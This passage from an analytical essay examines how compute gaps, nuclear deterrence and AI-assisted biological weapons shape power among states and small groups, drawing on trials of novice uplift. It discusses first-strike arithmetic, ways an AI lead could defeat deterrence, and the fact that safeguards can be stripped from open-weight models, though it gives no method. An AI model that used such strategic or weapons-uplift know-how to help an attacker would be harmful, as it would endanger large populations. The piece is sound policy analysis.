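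But a follower's lag might shrink, because part of it comes from having less compute, and that part should get shorter as methods improve faster. If efficiency rose tenfold every five weeks instead of every year, a small actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's present level in less than four months, provided it learned each new method immediately.

A small actor probably wouldn't learn the leader's methods immediately. If progress were ten times faster, a three-month delay in copying a method and training a model with it would leave the small actor as far behind as a delay of two and a half years does now. Secrecy would then protect a leader better than a large budget does.

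A commercial developer has a strong reason to release its models, because sales pay for its chips. But if a few months of secrecy could put it years ahead, it might prefer to keep them to itself. Small actors would then lose distillation and up-to-date open-weight models at about the time they needed them most.

### Few chips, few agents

A small actor that matched the leader's best model would still have few chips to run it on. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper estimate that the world's compute could soon support nearly 2 billion AI agents if they used cheap models. An actor with 0.01% of that compute could run about 200,000 agents, a large workforce for a small company or a poor country, but an actor with 10% could run a thousand times as many, about 200 million.

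Some tasks require running many more copies of a model than others. An actor that needs one good design or one answer to a hard question may need only a few copies of a capable model, so cheap AI could be dangerous in the hands of people with very little compute. Running an economy or defending a country's computer networks takes a great many copies. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders could keep an advantage by running more copies or faster ones, even when their models are no better than anyone else's.

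AI research also takes many copies of a model running at once, so a small actor that caught up would struggle to stay level. Suppose it stole the leader's best model but had only a thousandth of the leader's chips. If a thousand times as many researchers speed up progress 25-fold, as in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the small actor would make about two weeks' progress while the leader made a year's, and probably less, because it would also be short of compute for experiments. It could keep up only by copying the leader's advances or stealing again.

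Buying more chips takes money that small actors don't have. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. If costs scale in proportion, $38 million would pay for one megawatt. A small actor could use its AI to earn money and spend that on chips, but the leader can do the same. If both earn the same return on each chip and reinvest all of it, a leader that starts with a thousand times as many chips will keep that ratio.

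Pooling compute would help only if the actors were numerous or fairly large. A hundred actors with 0.01% of the world's compute each would have 1% together, less than Moonshot and other Chinese developers have access to collectively. Ten actors with 1% each would have 10%, about as much as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

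## Can weapons of mass destruction make up for a lack of computing capacity?

Nuclear weapons can probably protect a country with very little compute from invasion, but they are much worse at winning concessions and can't give it a share in AI-driven growth. That protection depends on keeping the weapons safe from a rival with far better AI. Cheaper weapons, especially biological ones, might let small groups threaten everybody without making any of them a serious contender for power.

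A country has a veto if it can do so much damage that no rival dares to override it on the matters it cares about most. Having a veto is different from catching up in AI, which takes chips, factories and skilled people.

### What North Korea's weapons have secured

North Korea's nuclear weapons give it a veto, but it has almost no other source of power. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that it had about 50 nuclear warheads in January 2025, against about 3,700 in the US military stockpile. South Korea's central bank estimated the North's economy at about $32 billion in 2024, roughly 0.03% of world output. If North Korea spent a year's output on chips at $20,000 per H100-equivalent, it could buy 1.6 million, slightly fewer than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

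Those 50 warheads seem to be enough to deter an invasion. In his chapter on nuclear weapons in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), James Fearon argues that before the nuclear age, a country like North Korea would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today it can deter an invasion without an ally, even though the United States has far more warheads, tanks and money.

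Nuclear weapons are probably not the only reason North Korea hasn't been invaded. It first tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody had invaded it in the 53 years between the end of the Korean War and that test. For most of that time it had Chinese protection and enough artillery near the border to devastate Seoul.

North Korea's nuclear programme has earned it little in concessions. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its production of plutonium in return for fuel oil and two power reactors, which nobody finished building. American food and energy aid between 1995 and 2008 averaged less than $100 million a year. In 2019 Kim Jong Un offered to close the country's main nuclear complex if the most damaging sanctions were lifted, and President Trump refused. North Korea has made far more money from theft. The FBI blames it for stealing $1.5 billion of cryptocurrency in a single attack in 2025.

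Fearon's chapter suggests why a veto is easier to use for defence than for extortion. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A side should accept a risk no greater than the value it places on what is in dispute divided by what it would lose in the war. Suppose each side would lose 100 in a war. If North Korea's leaders value staying in power at 90, they will accept a risk of up to 90%, while the United States will accept no more than 2% if it values removing them at only 2.

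Now suppose North Korea demands a large shipment of AI chips. The chips are worth 5 to it, so it will risk no more than 5%. Refusing might be worth 10 to the United States, mainly because other nuclear states would make the same demand if this one succeeded. The United States can outbid North Korea here, although it lost the auction over the regime's survival. (All of these values are invented.)

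Weapons of mass destruction are even less likely to secure a country a share in growth. If AI multiplied the output of the leading countries a hundredfold while North Korea's output stayed the same, North Korea's share of the total would fall from 0.03% to about 0.0003%. It might still be safe from invasion, but it would have no say in what the others built or which resources in space they claimed. A threat of war to stop them would be more like a threat made to obtain chips than one made to defend the regime.

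### Why a large AI lead might undo deterrence

Deterrence works only if enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unbearable damage in return, which strategists call a secure second strike. Some writers expect superintelligence to eliminate this ability. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the leader's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

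In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways a country could deny its rival a second strike. It could find and destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to launch, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes the most concrete case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. He thinks that high costs, rather than the laws of physics, have protected nuclear forces so far. If AI made engineering cheap, the leading power could launch enough radar satellites to spot submarine wakes and track mobile missile launchers, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and keep tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise weapons could also use smaller warheads.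 He estimates that a first strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

His argument depends on what strategists call the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can overwhelm its rival's defences cheaply. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, defence would cost a tenth as much as attack.

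That example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, but Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware only about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. The United States could easily match North Korea's spending dollar for dollar, and probably Russia's, since the US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Matching China's spending would be much harder.

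Making rockets even ten times cheaper would take more than cheap engineers. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research and administration made up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free and production costs stayed the same, rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. But Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too. A device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price includes so much design and testing.

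Small arsenals are the most vulnerable. Winter-Levy mentions a proposed American missile defence that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. That is $175 billion a year, more than five times North Korea's annual output but about 0.55% of America's. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, the same system would cost 0.055% of annual output. Growth alone could therefore weaken a poor country's nuclear deterrent, even without a breakthrough in detection.

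### Why hidden weapons might preserve it

An attacker has to destroy nearly everything at the same time. The table gives the chance of destroying every launcher, assuming success against each one is independent.

| Hidden launchers | 95% chance against each | 99% against each | 99.9% against each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Almost nil | 13% | 82% |

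One missed submarine could be enough to ruin the plan, since Winter-Levy says a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must value victory before a first strike makes sense:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is what the attacker loses by striking, apart from retaliation. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the rival has 50 launchers and the strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one, victory must be worth at least 67 for the strike to be worthwhile. If the chance for each launcher rises to 99.9%, the threshold falls to about 6. A small improvement in detection can make a first strike far more tempting.

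But the attacker would have to believe the 99.9% figure. A rival can build decoys, play recorded submarine sounds underwater, or hang netting over roads to hide its launchers from satellites. If there is a one-in-five chance that these tricks have fooled the whole detection system, the threshold goes back up to 33. No country can rehearse the attack against the real targets, so an attacker's leaders would be relying on an untested estimate. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system to have found every Chinese weapon.

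Many of these countermeasures are cheap and need no advanced AI. Fearon adds that a state worried about missile defence could hide some of its weapons abroad in advance, or deliver them by other means. Russia, for example, is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo. Destroying a government might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order a response if Britain has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead.

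People have long disagreed about whether a first strike must destroy an enemy's entire arsenal to be worthwhile. Many academics think that losing even a few cities would be unacceptable, and therefore that destroying 90% of an arsenal achieves little. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A leader who took that view might be willing to threaten war with much less than a perfect first strike, so AI could matter politically well before it made deterrence fail completely.

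Fearon's case is the more convincing one for Russia and China over the next few years, because they have large, varied forces and strong reasons to protect them. The case is weaker for North Korea, and weaker for every country if robots can build satellites, drones and interceptors in vast numbers. Patell and Guest similarly consider it unclear whether AI could ever give a decisive strategic advantage over nuclear states, because many demanding conditions would have to hold at once.

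### Would nuclear states have time to adapt?

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can respond. In a partial precedent from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but the United States never came close to being able to find and destroy all Soviet weapons.

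A fast takeoff could open a wider gap. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, a rival could make a century of progress in that time. Decoys and netting would be quicker to deploy, but they might not be enough.

Whether a deterrent survives also depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software could find patterns in satellite and sonar data that a country already collects, and its rivals might not notice that anything had changed. They would have more warning of an industrial explosion, because they could see satellites being launched and factories being built. But a software explosion would be limited by existing sensors and weapons, so it seems more likely to weaken a deterrent than to remove it.

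Fear of losing a deterrent could be dangerous even if mistaken. Rendall and colleagues warn that it might make states quick to strike in a crisis and might lead them to give more officers, or an automated system, the authority to launch. *Against racing to AGI* adds that the mere impression that a rival could locate a country's missiles might undermine deterrence.

Pimpale considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or military compute, but notes that the leader would have little reason to sign one that helped only its rival. The lagging country might instead try to sabotage the leader's AI projects while it still could. If its arsenal were secure, it would have less to fear from falling behind, so war and sabotage would be less tempting.

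### Which countries would still count as powers?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons. By SIPRI's 2025 figures, which include retired warheads, Russia has about 45% of the world's warheads and the United States 42%, so the effective number of nuclear powers, weighted by warheads, is about 2.6. This number is a poor guide to how many countries have a veto, because 50 warheads may protect a government nearly as well as 5,000.

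If deterrence still works, all nine nuclear-armed states could probably refuse demands that threatened their survival. The United States might have most of the world's compute and an economy a hundred times the size of Russia's, yet still be unable to remove the Russian government by force. The outcome would be multipolar in the sense that no state could overrule all the others, though some of them would have little influence beyond their own borders.

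*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a very different result because it assumes that the first country to build artificial general intelligence will dominate its rivals in every domain. On that assumption, waiting offers no safety and each side has a strong reason to race. If nuclear forces survived, the loser of the race would be poorer and weaker but not helpless, and both sides could safely be more patient.

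If deterrence fails, the smallest arsenals would probably lose their value first. The distribution of compute would then be a much better guide to who could resist the leader, and one country currently has far more compute than any other.

### Does AI put biological weapons within reach?

Fearon worries more about AI spreading weapons of mass destruction to small groups than about a single country with overwhelming weapons. Biological weapons are the main concern because they might require far less money and equipment than nuclear ones.

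By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on difficult laboratory questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). But nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work successfully.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on practical tasks. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

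AI made no clear difference to the main result. About 5% of the people with AI (roughly four people) completed all the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without it (roughly five), so one person's luck could have changed the ranking. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Active Site estimates that AI multiplied the average novice's chance of success by between 0.69 and 2.4, which makes a very large benefit unlikely but a moderate one possible.

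The result surprised most forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the outcome, and their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. After learning the result, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, including accidents, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

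AI helps far more with work on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a comparison of such trials, reports that the study had 57 novices and that AI made them 4.16 times as accurate. It also lists a 2024 OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, which found at most a mild benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

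The 2025 laboratory result is out of date. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in the trial had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models were more accurate. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only thing holding the novices back. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak warn that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on a lack of laboratory experience as a safeguard.

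A newer test points the other way, but it is very weak evidence. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a written planning exercise that compared a new model, Beam, with the open-weight Kimi K3. The report concluded that neither model materially helped novices, but the sample was tiny, one participant's result was an outlier, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Scientists may also be a more important group to watch than novices. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which Anthropic stopped users from doing potentially dangerous biological research with its Claude models, and in all five they were scientists. People who already have training and equipment need much less help, so AI might make them dangerous first.

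Even a working biological weapon would be a poor substitute for a nuclear deterrent. The disease could spread back to the people who released it. A secret programme can't deter anyone, and revealing it would invite an attack and give others time to prepare defences. Such weapons are better suited to causing a disaster than to protecting a country or bargaining for a share of its neighbours' wealth.

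### What if thousands of groups had a veto?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, he asked what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy for almost anyone to make. A few people in any large population would be willing to use them, whatever the consequences for themselves.

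His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves its present "semi-anarchic" condition, in which policing is imperfect, global governance is weak, and people have widely varying motives. He argued that nobody had good grounds to rule this out, though he didn't claim to know it was true. The paper also covers dangers from powerful states, such as a technology that makes it safe to strike first.

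The danger rises quickly with the number of people who have such a weapon. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of using it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them uses it in a given year is about 0.9% with nine holders and 63% with a thousand. Deterrence would help little against people who didn't mind dying or could stay anonymous.

A bargain between a few major powers would also be much harder to keep if small groups had weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China each have a large stake in AI-driven growth, so both would lose heavily if an agreement collapsed. A small group with such a weapon could wreck the agreement and have little to lose. The major powers could try to buy such groups off, but if each demanded 1% of the gains, a hundred groups would take everything. Each payment would also encourage others to acquire a weapon.

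Cheaper AI could make this worse, because a model that is months or years behind the best might still be good enough to cause a catastrophe. A group could therefore gain a veto long before it had a chance of catching up.

### Would the remedies concentrate power?

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that distinguishes lone attackers from states. Governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by restricting information and materials, but mostly have to deter a state programme. The analysis recommends nine layers of defence to cover both.

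Countries with most of the compute could enforce rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who wrote another chapter of the Perry World House volume, proposes extending existing rules on weapons of mass destruction to the outputs of AI systems. Countries that refused inspections could lose access to new chips, be sanctioned or, in extreme cases, face military action by a coalition.

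Nuclear non-proliferation has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But enriching uranium takes large facilities that are hard to hide, while biological programmes are easier to conceal. The Soviet Union ran a huge one in violation of a treaty it had signed. Chips are a better target for inspectors than laboratories, at least while dangerous models need a lot of chips.

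This approach would give the countries that control the chips a great deal of power over everyone else. They could use the same inspections and export bans to keep a competitor from catching up, and could easily call this a safety measure. The nuclear rules already let five countries keep weapons forbidden to most others. Under a similar arrangement for AI, the privileged group might be just the United States and China. Fearon thinks the two have a common interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, though AI's many peaceful uses would make that extremely difficult.

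Safeguards on AI models are less intrusive. A developer can train its models to refuse dangerous requests and block users who keep trying, as Anthropic did in its five cases, though Gounder points out that no law required it to. But people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which are only months behind the best models, so protecting the leading models might delay a determined group by less than a year. Governments could gain more time by restricting open-weight releases, but that would also take away the main legal way for small countries and companies to get powerful AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends the opposite, keeping frontier AI available to many parties.

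Better defences seem the least likely to concentrate power, provided that countries share them. Earlier detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and protective equipment would make an attack less damaging whoever launched it, and a country doesn't become more vulnerable when its neighbour is vaccinated. Brundage suggests building up these defences while only the best models are dangerous.

But a defence that only one country has can also be used to coerce others. A government whose people were immune to a disease could threaten other countries with it, just as a government with a perfect missile shield could threaten a nuclear war it expected to survive. The country with the most compute would probably develop such protections first. If it kept them to itself, neither terrorists nor rival states could veto its actions with weapons of mass destruction.
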